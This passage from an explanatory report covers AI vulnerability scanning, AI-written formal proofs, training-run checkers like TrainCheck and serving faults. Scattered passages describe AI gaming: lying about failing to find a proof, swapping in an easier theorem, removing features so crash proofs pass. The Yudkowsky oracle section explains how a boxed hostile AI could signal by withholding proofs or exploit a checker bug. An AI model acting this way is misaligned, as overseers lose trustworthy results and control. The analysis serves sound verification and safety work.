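| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
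| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

By November, Anthropic had reported 1,862 findings after an outside firm reviewed them. It had sent another 3,225 to maintainers without review, as some maintainers had asked. Those 3,225 may include false alarms. Many confirmed bugs remain unreported because Anthropic lacks the capacity to report them.

#### The 94% confirmation rate

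The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed by November, which is impressive for an AI tool searching unfamiliar code. But the rate may not apply to the 31,590 candidates they had not reviewed. Echo, a software security company, warned of the May figures that the reviewed candidates were unlikely to be a random sample, according to Help Net Security.

The confirmation rate mostly reflects findings that Mythos Preview rated as serious. In Anthropic's May figures, the model had rated about 27% of all candidates as high or critical, but these made up about 90% of those that people had reviewed, because Anthropic sends the most serious candidates for review first. The rate could be lower for less serious candidates, for which there may have been less evidence of a real danger.

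"Confirmed" bugs here also include real bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, such as those outside the project's threat model. Anthropic itself considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, although patches take a long time to appear.

Many of the findings were duplicates. VulnCheck examined Anthropic's ledger, a public register of findings that the company has reported or plans to report. In November it contained 7,349 entries, of which 1,654 were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). In September Garrity had counted only two duplicates. Reproducing bugs cannot identify duplicates, because two reports of one real bug will both reproduce. Garrity asked how the 94.2% rate accounted for duplicates. Anthropic counts a duplicate of a real bug as confirmed, which partly answers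 the question. The rate is therefore the share of reports that described real bugs, and it does not show how many distinct bugs Claude found.

#### Overstated severity

Claude has been much better at finding bugs than at judging how serious they are. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Claude Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real, but agreed that the severity was high or critical in only 62.4% of cases. In Garrity's count of findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

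Echo looked at 27 findings that had received a CVE, an identifier in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview had overstated the severity of 13 and understated that of one. Only one of the eight findings it had rated critical kept that rating. In one case, it reported that an attacker could control other users' workflows in Temporal Server, a program that coordinates long-running tasks. The maintainers rated the problem low because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential.

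This is partly because source code often does not show who holds a credential or how companies install the software. A threat model can supply some of that information, and Apache now orders its reports by how people use the software as well as by severity. But until the ratings improve, a team that works through findings in the model's order will spend time on minor bugs before reaching more serious ones.

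#### 629 patches or 217

Anthropic's dashboard of 2 November counts 629 patched vulnerabilities, but VulnCheck found only 217 patched ones in Anthropic's disclosure ledger. The two figures probably measure different things. The dashboard counts a vulnerability as soon as the maintainers release a fix. The ledger omits the project and the type of bug until a disclosure window closes, and Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full details, according to Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*.

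The ledger had 4,866 entries marked as disclosed but not fixed and 217 marked as fixed. The total of 5,083 is almost exactly the 5,087 that the dashboard lists as reported. So the other 412 patched vulnerabilities are probably among the 4,866, and the ledger does not yet show their fixes.

The 45-day wait cannot explain the whole difference. In September, the dashboard already showed 421 patches and the ledger 202. Nearly all of those 421 should have passed the waiting period two months later, but the ledger had gained only 15 fixes. Anthropic may have granted extensions or been slow to update the entries. Garrity complained in September that the company updated the ledger rarely and in bulk. The higher figure is therefore plausible, but outsiders cannot yet check most of it.

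Garrity also calculated the fixes as a share of all candidates, which gives less than 1%. That makes the result look worse than it is, because Anthropic had not yet reported most candidates to anyone who could fix them. Of the 5,087 it had reported, maintainers had patched 12% by Anthropic's count and 4% by VulnCheck's. Even 12% is low for a seven-month-old project, although many of the reports were recent.

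### The triage bottleneck

Anthropic blames the gap between finding vulnerabilities and fixing them mainly on a shortage of people to do triage, the work of confirming reports and deciding which matter most. In May it said progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch vulnerabilities. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. On 8 October it said it had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had been able to review only about 6,000. By 2 November it had almost 9,000 more candidates but had reviewed only a few hundred more.

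Waiting to report vulnerabilities also wastes work. By September, Garrity had found 18 published cases in which maintainers fixed a vulnerability before Anthropic reported it. Other people with capable models can search the same code, and some of them may be attackers.

Anthropic's free OSS Scanner service sends findings to open-source maintainers without human review. Maintainers have to enrol, and they can pause the reports or leave. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes it as a service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious vulnerabilities. Before the launch, professional security testers checked 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version. Anthropic said 85 met its standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other reports or known issues, and one was invalid.

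The curl project enrolled in October and received 45 reports on 5 November. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Stenberg had so far analysed 34 of them and judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities. Stenberg later wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that his team had confirmed only five vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 reports described ordinary bugs, and three described things that were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

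Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Anthropic's test had covered findings that the scanner rated high or critical, while the scanner rated 44 of the curl reports low and one medium. Curl had also recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but far too often called bugs vulnerabilities. He also found them much too long, and most of the problems were ones no user had ever run into. If future reports are equally trivial, he may reconsider taking part.

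His team still had to read every report, and some repairs were unfinished when he wrote. Sending findings directly to maintainers removes one queue but adds to the maintainers' own. This can still be worthwhile if they have spare time, because they know the code and can reject irrelevant findings faster than an outside firm can. In August, Anthropic also put $35 million in credits into a fund that supports patching and automated scanning for open-source projects, according to TNW (2026).

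This problem is smaller for companies that review their own code. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a commercial scanning tool, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies being able to repair their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process. An AI company checking its own training software would have the same advantage. Automatic repair could reduce the work further, but someone would still have to check each repair, and developers may come to trust the tool too easily.

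### AI companies' own code

There is much less published evidence about AI review inside the companies that build AI. Anthropic says it uses Claude to review its own code and has found it "extremely effective" at securing its systems, but it gives no count of missed faults or false alarms. Anthropic also estimates that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. This estimate is more informative because it is based on faults that did real damage, but it concerns the chat service, not the training of the model behind it.

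In OpenAI's work on CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues ran their critics on ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless" and found hundreds of errors, even though most of those tasks did not involve code. An AI reviewer can therefore find faults that people missed in the material used to build another AI system, but the work does not show how many errors remained.

Success on open-source software may not transfer well to training code. Most of the published CVE records on Anthropic's dashboard concern memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer or using memory after the program has released it. Languages like C allow these errors, and tools can often expose them by making the program crash. Much training code is in Python, which normally prevents them. A typical fault in training code might give some training examples too much weight. The program would finish without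 reporting an error but produce a slightly worse model, so a reviewer would have no crash to reproduce.

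## AI tools that prove code meets a specification

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification for every input the specification covers, so it can rule out whole classes of fault. A tool that only searches code for faults cannot show that none remain. Formal verification was rare for decades because experts had to write the proofs by hand. General language models can now write many of these proofs, and a proof-checking program checks whether each one is valid. The best-known results concern ordinary software and pure mathematics, not the design of a general AI system.

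### Searching for a proof and checking it

Finding a proof can take a long search with many failed attempts, but checking a finished one takes no insight. Proof systems such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are large programs with libraries and automatic helpers, but each accepts a proof only if a small proof checker, called the kernel, verifies it.

The proof's validity does not depend on the AI's honesty, because the proof checker's kernel rejects any proof that contains a gap. A dishonest model could still falsely report that it had failed to find a proof, or prove a slightly different theorem without saying so.

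The work usually goes as follows.

1. Someone writes the specification, such as "the routine sorts any list of numbers".
2. Someone turns it into a theorem about a particular program, in the checker's formal language. Every word now needs an exact definition, including "sorts".
3. The AI searches for a proof. It writes a script of steps, such as "treat the empty list separately from longer lists".
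4. The checker runs the script. It either accepts the whole proof or stops where a step fails.
5. The AI receives the error message. In systems like Rocq it can also see the proof state, which lists the facts available at that point and the statement it still has to prove.
6. The AI tries again. It may repair the script, prove a helper theorem first, or decide that the program itself is wrong and correct that. After a set number of failures it stops and asks a person.

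If the AI never finds a proof, people learn little, because the program may be faulty, the theorem may be false for some unimportant reason, or the AI may not be good enough to prove it.

### A sorting routine that returns nothing

Suppose a company asks an AI for a sorting routine, and its specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. The AI could submit a routine that ignores its input and always returns an empty list. An empty list has no two numbers out of order, so the routine meets the specification, and this is easy to prove. The checker correctly accepts the proof.

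The specification lacks a condition linking the output to the input. Several plausible versions of that condition are still too weak.

| What the specification requires | A routine that passes without sorting properly | Output for [3, 1, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending order | Returns an empty list | [] |
| Ascending order and the same length as the input | Returns the right number of zeros | [0, 0, 0] |
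| Ascending order and the same values as the input, ignoring repeats | Drops repeated numbers | [1, 3] |
| Ascending order and each value exactly as often as in the input | None | [1, 3, 3] |

In symbols, the condition in the last row is count(v, sort(L)) = count(v, L) for every list L and every number v. The empty-list routine now fails, because the input [3, 1, 3] contains two 3s and the output contains none. The theorem is false for that routine, so the AI cannot prove it and has to write a different routine.

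Insertion sort is one simple routine that works. It sorts everything except the first number, then inserts that number where it belongs. The AI would prove it correct by induction, showing that it works for the empty list and that if it works for lists of n numbers, it also works for lists of n + 1. A first attempt might get stuck because nobody has yet proved that inserting a number into an ordered list leaves the list ordered. The proof state would show that this fact is missing. The AI would prove it separately, prove that insertion adds one copy of the new number and changes no other count, and then finish the main proof.

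The finished proof covers lists of every length, which testing never could, but it does not cover speed. A routine that tries every ordering until it finds an ascending one also meets the specification. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 orderings, so at a billion orderings a second the routine could take 77 years.

### From person-years to half an hour

The traditional benchmark for this kind of work is seL4, the first general-purpose kernel (the core of an operating system) formally proved to meet its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). CompCert, a verified compiler for the C programming language, also took person-years of manual work. Few companies could justify that much effort.

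Baldur, an early AI system, took over only the search for proofs. The theorems and definitions already existed, so it did not have to decide what to prove. It was much narrower than the models people use for this now. Computer scientists led by the University of Massachusetts Amherst built it by further training a language model, which Google had trained for mathematics, on proofs written for Isabelle. Baldur wrote a whole proof at once, and if Isabelle rejected it, the model received the failed proof and the error message and tried again. Together with Thor, another proving tool, it proved nearly 66% of the test theorems, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers develop technique to prevent software bugs* (2024).

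That decision can be much of the work. In 2025 a researcher at Galois, a formal methods company, tried the general agent Claude Code on an old paper about programs that do several things at once. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how the agent planned the work, wrote definitions, stated theorems with placeholder proofs and then replaced these with real ones. The researcher managed the project and wrote almost no Lean code. About halfway through the plan, the researcher and the agent had 2,535 lines of Lean.

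The researcher was surprised that this worked at all, but thought it was slower than doing the job by hand. Sometimes the agent got a concept wrong in a way that caused no error in Lean, wrote the mistake into its comments, and later relied on those comments. Undoing these mistakes took a long time and required an expert. The researcher was highly confident in the theorems but less confident in the formalisation as a whole, because more than 60% of the code was definitions. Lean can check that a theorem about "permissions" follows from the definition of a permission, but not that this definition matches the one in the paper.

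By 2026 an agent could complete a modest project without anyone managing it. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (Fang and Xiong, 2026), the general model Claude Opus 4.7 built a program that imitates a processor (an interpreter) for RISC-V, an open processor design. The agent received 47 RISC-V instructions from the official manual and wrote a plan, a definition in Rocq, a specification and a proof for each one. A separate tool then converted the definitions into C++.

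One instruction, JALR, makes the processor jump to a calculated address and save the address it should return to. The agent's specification for JALR stated what both addresses must be and required the memory and all other registers (the processor's small internal stores) to stay the same. Like the counting condition for sorting, this last requirement rules out faulty implementations that would otherwise pass, such as one that jumps correctly but corrupts another register.

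The agent finished within 30 minutes. It produced 1,859 lines of Rocq, which became 2,848 lines of C++. The result passed all 265 tests the model had written, and 12 hours of fuzzing with 98.2 million inputs caused no crash.

Fang and Xiong repeated the task with Dafny, a language that uses an automatic solver for proofs. The agent wrote 2,070 lines in 30 minutes but did not finish. When the solver timed out, its output gave no useful information about why, so the agent kept guessing, whereas Rocq had shown it exactly what was left to prove. Fang and Xiong ran each system only once, so this is weak evidence that Rocq is better in general. But the Galois researcher also found that Claude Code became noticeably better at proofs after gaining a tool for inspecting the proof state.

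The interpreter still depends on several things that Rocq did not check. Fang and Xiong assumed that the tool that produced the C++ preserves the meaning of the Rocq definitions. The 88 lines of ordinary C++ that handle input and output have no proofs. Most importantly, the model wrote both the specifications and the code, and nobody reviewed either. Fang and Xiong's claim that a faulty implementation cannot pass verification is therefore true only relative to those specifications. If the model misread the manual in the same way when writing the code, the specification and the tests, the proofs and tests would still pass. After repeated failures, the agent re-examines the theorem and may rewrite it. This can correct a misstated theorem, but it also lets the agent replace a hard theorem with an easier one.

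### The trusted base

A proof's trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof to mean what it seems to mean. The AI that found the proof is not part of this base unless it also wrote one of the parts below.

| Part of the trusted base | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Specification | It omits or misstates a requirement |
| Definitions | A term in the theorem does not have its ordinary meaning |
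| Axioms and checker | Someone adds a false axiom, or a bug lets an invalid step through |
| Link between code and logic | The theorem describes a simplified or mistranslated program |
| Compiler and runtime | The program that runs behaves differently from the one in the proof |
| Model of the hardware and operating system | The real machine does something the model excludes |

#### The statement and the axioms

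A bug in the kernel could undermine every proof that relies on it, but kernels are small, and people can run the same proof through a second, separately written checker. An AI could cheat more easily by changing what the kernel has to check. Lean lets users add their own axioms, and a file can compile even if its main theorem differs subtly from the one people wanted. *Updates* (2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, warns newcomers that it is not enough for a file to compile. It recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate folder and using two tools, SafeVerify and Comparator, to check the AI's finished proofs against them.

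This kind of check matters most for proofs that are too long for anyone to read. In 2026 a team of Claude agents using a general research model wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in the 1990s. The agents wrote about 13 million lines in a little under two weeks. A team of people had earlier needed six years and about 150,000 lines to formalise the Feit-Thompson theorem. According to Anthropic, Lean checked the Fermat proof, which uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a comparator confirmed that the theorem matches the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Mathlib, Lean's community library. A sceptic can therefore examine one short statement and three axioms instead of 13 million lines.

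The same approach faces a harder test with the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof, and published 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a paper. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem* (2026) reported that no outside mathematician had yet vouched for the proof, and that number theorists still had to confirm that the code's final theorem states the Riemann Hypothesis. In the Associated Press article *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, Rutgers University mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that a proof that passes the computer's check has a very good chance of convincing him, but that he did not yet understand this one.

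#### The translation from code to logic

A theorem can be worded correctly and still be about the wrong program. Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) found this problem in their own audit tool in *From Language Models to Control Policies*. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, had written 174 short Python programs to control a simulated steel mill, which rolls a hot slab thinner over several passes. The audit tool translated each program into formulas for Z3, a conventional solver. Z3 looks for an input that breaks a given rule, and proves the rule if it can show that no such input exists.

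One rule said that the mill must never take a smaller reduction from a thicker slab. The tool reported a proof of this rule for 63 programs, including the one that performed best. But when the tool reached code that it could not translate, it kept the variable's old value. For the best program that value was 0, so Z3 analysed a program that never reduced the slab, which satisfies the rule. The real program breaks it. With a target of 5 mm, it sets a reduction of 2.0 mm for a 7.00 mm slab but only 0.7 mm for a 7.05 mm slab.

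Siboni and colleagues changed the translator to discard any uncertain value, and the tool could then prove the rule for none of the 174 programs. They also found that their encoding of another rule compared a formula with itself, so the tool had "proved" that rule for all 174 programs. The corrected version proved it for 98. Checking Z3's reasoning would have caught neither mistake, since both occurred before Z3 started. Neither rule was among the three that the researchers classed as safety rules, and the corrected tool proved those three for every program. The researchers concluded that verification tools need tests of their own.

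Their best program also had a fault that no rule covered. It never rolled a slab too thin, but it failed to finish 5 of 42 unfamiliar jobs. In one of these jobs, the target was 2 mm and the slab had reached 5.400015 mm. The remaining 3.400015 mm was slightly more than the 3.4 mm the mill allowed in one pass, so the program skipped its finishing step and requested a reduction of 0.5 mm. The simulator treats any request below 1 mm as no reduction, so the program repeated the request until time ran out. A mill that has stopped rolling never makes a slab too thin, so the program still met the thickness rule, but a rule requiring progress would have exposed the fault.

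#### The program that runs

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blogger tested lean-zip, a data compression program that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under 1 gigabyte returns the original. A program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so lean-zip needs its other theorems about the compression method. The blogger removed the proofs and documentation so that a Claude agent would not know anyone had verified the code, then told the agent to attack it.

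The agent ran more than 105 million fuzzing tests and found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code. It found two bugs that the proofs did not cover. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems and accepted whatever size was listed in a file. A 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime set aside n + 24 bytes, but 64-bit arithmetic starts again from zero after 2^64 − 1. If n was 2^64 − 1, the runtime set aside only 23 bytes, and the program could then write far more data than that space could hold. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 at the time, and no proof about lean-zip could have revealed it, because those proofs assume that the runtime works.

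CompCert has a similar record. Researchers who tested compilers with randomly generated programs found no bugs in its verified optimisation stages but found some in its unverified front end. In both cases, the proofs were very effective for the code they covered.

### Compiled code from 123 libraries

The largest test of AI proofs on existing software came in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with Theorem, a formal verification company, on open-source libraries that Google's OSS-Fuzz service already tests. Each fuzz test feeds data into a library through a particular entry point.

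Claude turned the fuzz tests into specifications and proved that programs using 239 entry points in 123 libraries would exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Each theorem covers every input up to a size limit, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives as 64 MB. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer could try only a tiny fraction of them.

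Rocq checked the proofs. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that they ran to 180 million lines, about 900 times as many as seL4's. However, length is a poor measure of what a proof achieves, and the seL4 team proved much more about their kernel than the absence of crashes.

The proofs apply to compiled machine code rather than the source code that programmers write, so they do not rely on the compiler being correct. But the machine code is for RISC-V processors, and most computers and phones use other designs, which need different machine code. According to the news site RBC-Ukraine, the proofs also assume a simplified model of Linux and cover only programs that do one thing at a time.

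The attempts to prove these theorems also exposed faults that fuzzers had missed for years. One was in an image decoder and appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. In a decompression program, a counter could drop below zero and cause the program to write outside its allotted memory. Claude repaired faults it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

A library can meet this specification and still give wrong answers. For example, an image decoder that always returned a blank picture would never crash. This is unlikely to matter for the original code, which many people already use, but it matters for the repairs, because Claude could stop a crash by removing the feature that caused it and the new proof would succeed. Someone would still have to run the library's ordinary tests to check that the repaired version works.

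### Writing the specification

As AI makes proofs easier to produce, more of the remaining work is deciding what to prove. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that several start-ups now hope to verify the world's software with AI. Someone must first define how each application should behave, he notes, and designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it. Anthropic and Theorem reduced this problem by choosing a property that almost every program should have, which is that it never crashes. Specifying this property takes little knowledge of what a library is for, whereas specifying that a library decodes an image correctly takes a full description of the image format.

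Succinct, a company that develops cryptographic software, used Claude to verify mathematical claims from one of its papers. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that writing the trusted base was harder than writing the proofs. Claude could produce proofs with little help because Lean rejected the bad ones, but people had to review the theorem statements. Comparing each English theorem with its Lean version line by line helped. The work also exposed an error in 30 pages of dense mathematics, where the paper claimed slightly stronger secrecy for one protocol than the protocol provides.

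Making a vague requirement exact can reveal a fault before any code is written. Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, began formal verification from a written design and found a faulty balance check within a few weeks. Its first finished proof covered a mathematical model of the balance checks, not the software itself. The company later proved that the C++ function performing the checks is equivalent to the model. Without this second proof, the code could have contained a mistake that was not in the model.

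Even a carefully stated theorem may cover only half of what people want proved. The Ethereum Foundation describes this limitation in a proof about SP1, Succinct's system for certifying that a program ran correctly. SP1 checks whether each step of a run satisfies certain equations. The proof shows that any step that satisfies the equations follows the official definition of the RISC-V instruction. It does not show that every correct step satisfies them, so SP1 may or may not be able to certify every correct run.

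The parts of a general AI system's design that are easiest to verify this way are conventional programs with short, exact rules. A good candidate is a permission filter with a rule such as "the agent can never open a personnel file". Some of the training code may also be suitable, since people can state exactly what a calculation should return. Proofs about the trained network itself have been much more limited, and there is no agreed formal definition of harm in the outside world.

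### A provability oracle

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has discussed an extreme way to separate searching for a proof from checking it. People choose a theorem in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics, and give it to a powerful AI sealed off from the world. The AI can send its work only to a proof checker, and nothing gets out unless the checker accepts it. In the strictest version, people learn only that the theorem has a proof, without seeing the proof itself.

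This would leave a hostile system with very little influence. It could not persuade anyone with an argument, because nobody would read what it wrote. If people asked it about 239 theorems, one for each of Anthropic's entry points, the yes-or-no answers would carry less information than a 30-character message. The system could not fake a yes, so it could send a message only by withholding proofs it had found. However, the system would still have to stay sealed off, and a fault in the checker like the one in Lean's runtime might let a specially written proof take over the machine that checks it.

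Yudkowsky's main objection is that the output may not be useful enough. He knows of no theorem whose proof would, by itself, do much to protect the world from other, less restricted AI systems. He has said he would be extremely interested if somebody found one, although he still wouldn't know how to build the AI safely.

Supporters of the idea can now point to software. Knowing that a widely used library never crashes is useful, and people can act on that answer without reading the proof. But people would often want the AI to write the software too. The oracle would then release whole programs, such as the 2,848 lines of C++ in Fang and Xiong's interpreter. Many programs can meet the same specification, and a hostile system could choose one that does harm that the specification does not cover. People could reduce this risk by writing the programs themselves or making the specification more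 complete, but either would bring back much of the labour that the AI was supposed to save.

The 2026 proofs make the oracle look more useful for computer security than it did when Yudkowsky described it. His objection still applies, because secure software in one place would not stop someone else from building a dangerous AI system.

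## Checking training code and trained networks

A company could prove its training code correct and still produce a dangerous AI system, because programmers do not write the system's behaviour. Training code shows a network examples, measures its errors and adjusts its numbers, called parameters, to reduce those errors. The network's behaviour depends on these parameters, which depend on the examples and scores used in training.

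For example, suppose a program trains a one-parameter model, y = w × x, by picking the w with the smallest error on the training examples. If the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), it learns w = 2. If someone has mislabelled them as (1, −2) and (2, −4), it learns w = −2. A proof that the program always finds the w with the smallest training error holds in both cases, so it can't show that the second model is wrong.

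Reviewers therefore also watch training runs for errors, prove limited properties of finished networks, and question trained models or examine their internal activity.

### Silent errors in training

A silent training error lets a run finish normally but leaves developers with a worse model than they intended, or a different one. Hugging Face, an AI company, had such an error in 2022 while training BLOOM-176B, a 176-billion-parameter language model, on 384 GPUs (the processors that do most AI computation). The run split most of the network's layers between GPUs, but some GPUs held full copies of certain small layers, the normalisation layers. These copies should have stayed identical, but a bug in DeepSpeed, a training library, capped the size of their updates on the first GPU only, so they slowly diverged.

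The loss, the standard measure of a model's error during training, looked normal, and so did accuracy. The developers took ten days to notice the problem, which they found while investigating a different one. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *Training with Confidence* that merging the copies and limiting the damage took another nine days.

The researchers collected 88 silent errors with known causes. Only about a third came from the users' own code. About as many came from training frameworks such as DeepSpeed, and most of the rest came from mathematical routines, hardware and compilers.

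Developers mostly look for such problems by watching the loss, which is noisy and gives few clues to their cause. The team training BloombergGPT, a language model for finance, took seven days to notice that the model's loss had stopped improving. Jiang and Huang said in a March 2026 talk, *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, that monitoring of AI training still lagged behind its importance.

### How TrainCheck learns its rules

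Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck to check what happens inside a training run. It is narrow in the strictest sense, since it is a conventional program that does only this job. Unlike most of the reviewers used on browsers and encryption libraries, it checks the training of AI systems, including language models. It works in five steps.

1. A developer chooses training programs that work well, such as a library's official examples.
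2. TrainCheck runs them and records which functions they call and how the model changes. It stores a short fingerprint of each block of parameters, which is enough to tell whether two blocks are equal.
3. It proposes rules from five templates. One template requires two values to match. Another requires one event to happen during another, so that, for example, every update step changes the parameters.
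4. For each proposed rule, it looks for conditions that separate the cases where the rule held from the cases where it failed. If it finds none, it discards the rule.
5. During a new run, it checks each rule whenever its conditions apply, and reports violations.

The fourth step matters most. As a simplified example, suppose TrainCheck proposes that two blocks of parameters should always be equal, and a good run contains these three pairs.

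| Pair of blocks | Parts of a split layer? | On different GPUs? | In GPU memory? | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one normalisation layer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two parts of one attention layer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two different normalisation layers | No | No | Yes | No |

The proposed rule fails for two of the three pairs. It holds for the third, which is the only pair that is on different GPUs and does not come from a split layer, so TrainCheck keeps the rule with those two conditions. It drops the condition "in GPU memory" because all three pairs meet it, including the two that break the rule.

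In the real data, 38 comparisons failed for each one that passed. A tool that kept only rules that usually hold would have discarded this rule, which catches the BLOOM bug. TrainCheck learned the rule from a run on just two GPUs. When the researchers reproduced the bug, it took effect in the second round of training and TrainCheck reported it in the third.

### What TrainCheck caught and missed

The researchers reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one round of training. Its reports identified the exact cause of 10 and came close for the other 8. Three detectors that monitored the loss and similar measures found only two errors between them, and a method that checks data dimensions found one. TrainCheck also helped uncover six previously unknown bugs.

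TrainCheck would probably catch a smaller share of arbitrary errors than the 18 out of 20 it caught here. Six of the 20 came from the study the researchers had used to design the templates, and people had already diagnosed all 20. The researchers also took the rules for each error from examples that used the relevant library. When they used five examples picked at random from tutorials, the average detection rate for the errors TrainCheck had already caught was 76%. One error involved a feature that only 1 of 15 DeepSpeed tutorials used, so random examples rarely produced the rule that would catch it.

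On programs with no known bugs, the false alarm rate stayed below 2% if TrainCheck had learned from five or six similar programs. That can still leave many false alarms to read, because six programs produce about 3,000 rules. The researchers cut these to the 100 they considered most important. When they investigated a model that had stopped learning, TrainCheck reported 100 violations, of which 48 were false alarms. These were easy to dismiss, since 26 of them concerned the absence of an operation that the model did not use. Of the 52 real violations, 33 were signs of the same missing update. The user had given the updating routine an old set of parameters, so it never changed the ones the model was using.

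TrainCheck usually slows realistic training by less than 2%, so developers could leave it on. It cannot follow code that a compiler has optimised or that is written in languages other than Python, and it does not check for poorly chosen settings. Its fingerprints cannot show that a number is slightly too large. More importantly for safety, a run that teaches a model to deceive people can satisfy every rule TrainCheck has learned, because the updates work correctly.

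Catching some faults before a long training run begins saves computing time. *torchtest2* (2026) presents a tool for doing this. It also describes an earlier tool, DeepChecker, which tests whether the starting loss has the expected value and whether the network can learn a single small batch of examples. An untrained classifier that gives ten categories equal probability should have a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, so a starting loss of 9 suggests a mistake in the data, the starting parameters or the loss calculation. A network that cannot learn a small batch may have the same fault as the model that had stopped learning.

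Proofs about training code hold only if the hardware works, so they can't catch hardware faults, and hardware needs separate checks. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) studied GPUs that silently produce wrong results. Many of these faults appeared as the chips aged, and chips that passed general stress tests often failed on particular training data. The paper's diagnostic system, SDCHunter, reruns the exact workload and data that triggered a failure. ByteDance used it to deal with 40 incidents.

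### Faults in serving a trained model

A sound network can also give bad answers because of the software that runs it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the service that delivers Claude to users. They degraded Claude's responses in August and September 2025 without changing the trained networks.

The first fault sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads traffic between servers made the fault worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others.

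The second fault, from 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (words or pieces of words) that made no sense in context. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer.

The third fault was a compiler bug. To choose the next token, the software first finds the most probable ones, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method for this. The bug sometimes made that method return completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024, written for a different problem, had accidentally hidden the bug. In August 2025, engineers fixed what they thought was the underlying cause and removed the workaround, which exposed the bug. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and even on whether debugging tools were on.

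Anthropic already ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released changes to a small group first. Its evaluations did not detect the decline that users noticed, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. The growing number of user complaints prompted the investigation.

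Narrower checks could have helped, such as a rule that the most probable token must always be among the candidates. TrainCheck uses similar rules to catch errors that do not show up in the loss. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters, developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. Live testing matters because a reviewer who examined the same network on a correctly configured server would have found nothing wrong.

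### Proving properties of a trained network

Neural network verification proves that a trained network has some property for every input in a stated range. A typical property is that an image classifier keeps the same label if no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of its full range. The verifiers are conventional programs that work on the trained weights, so the training method does not matter.

The simplest method uses interval bounds. The verifier starts with the lowest and highest value of each input and calculates lower and upper bounds on the value of each later unit. The true output always lies within its bounds, but they can be much too wide.

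Suppose a tiny network has two hidden units that both equal h, where h lies between 0 and 1, and its output is the first unit minus the second. The output is always h − h = 0. Interval bounds treat the two units as if they could vary separately, so they put the lowest output at 0 − 1 = −1 and the highest at 1 − 0 = 1.

Suppose we want to prove that the output stays between −0.6 and 0.6. The bounds of −1 and 1 are too wide to prove this, so the verifier splits the range of h in half.

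- If h is between 0 and 0.5, the output is between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5.
- If h is between 0.5 and 1, the output is between 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

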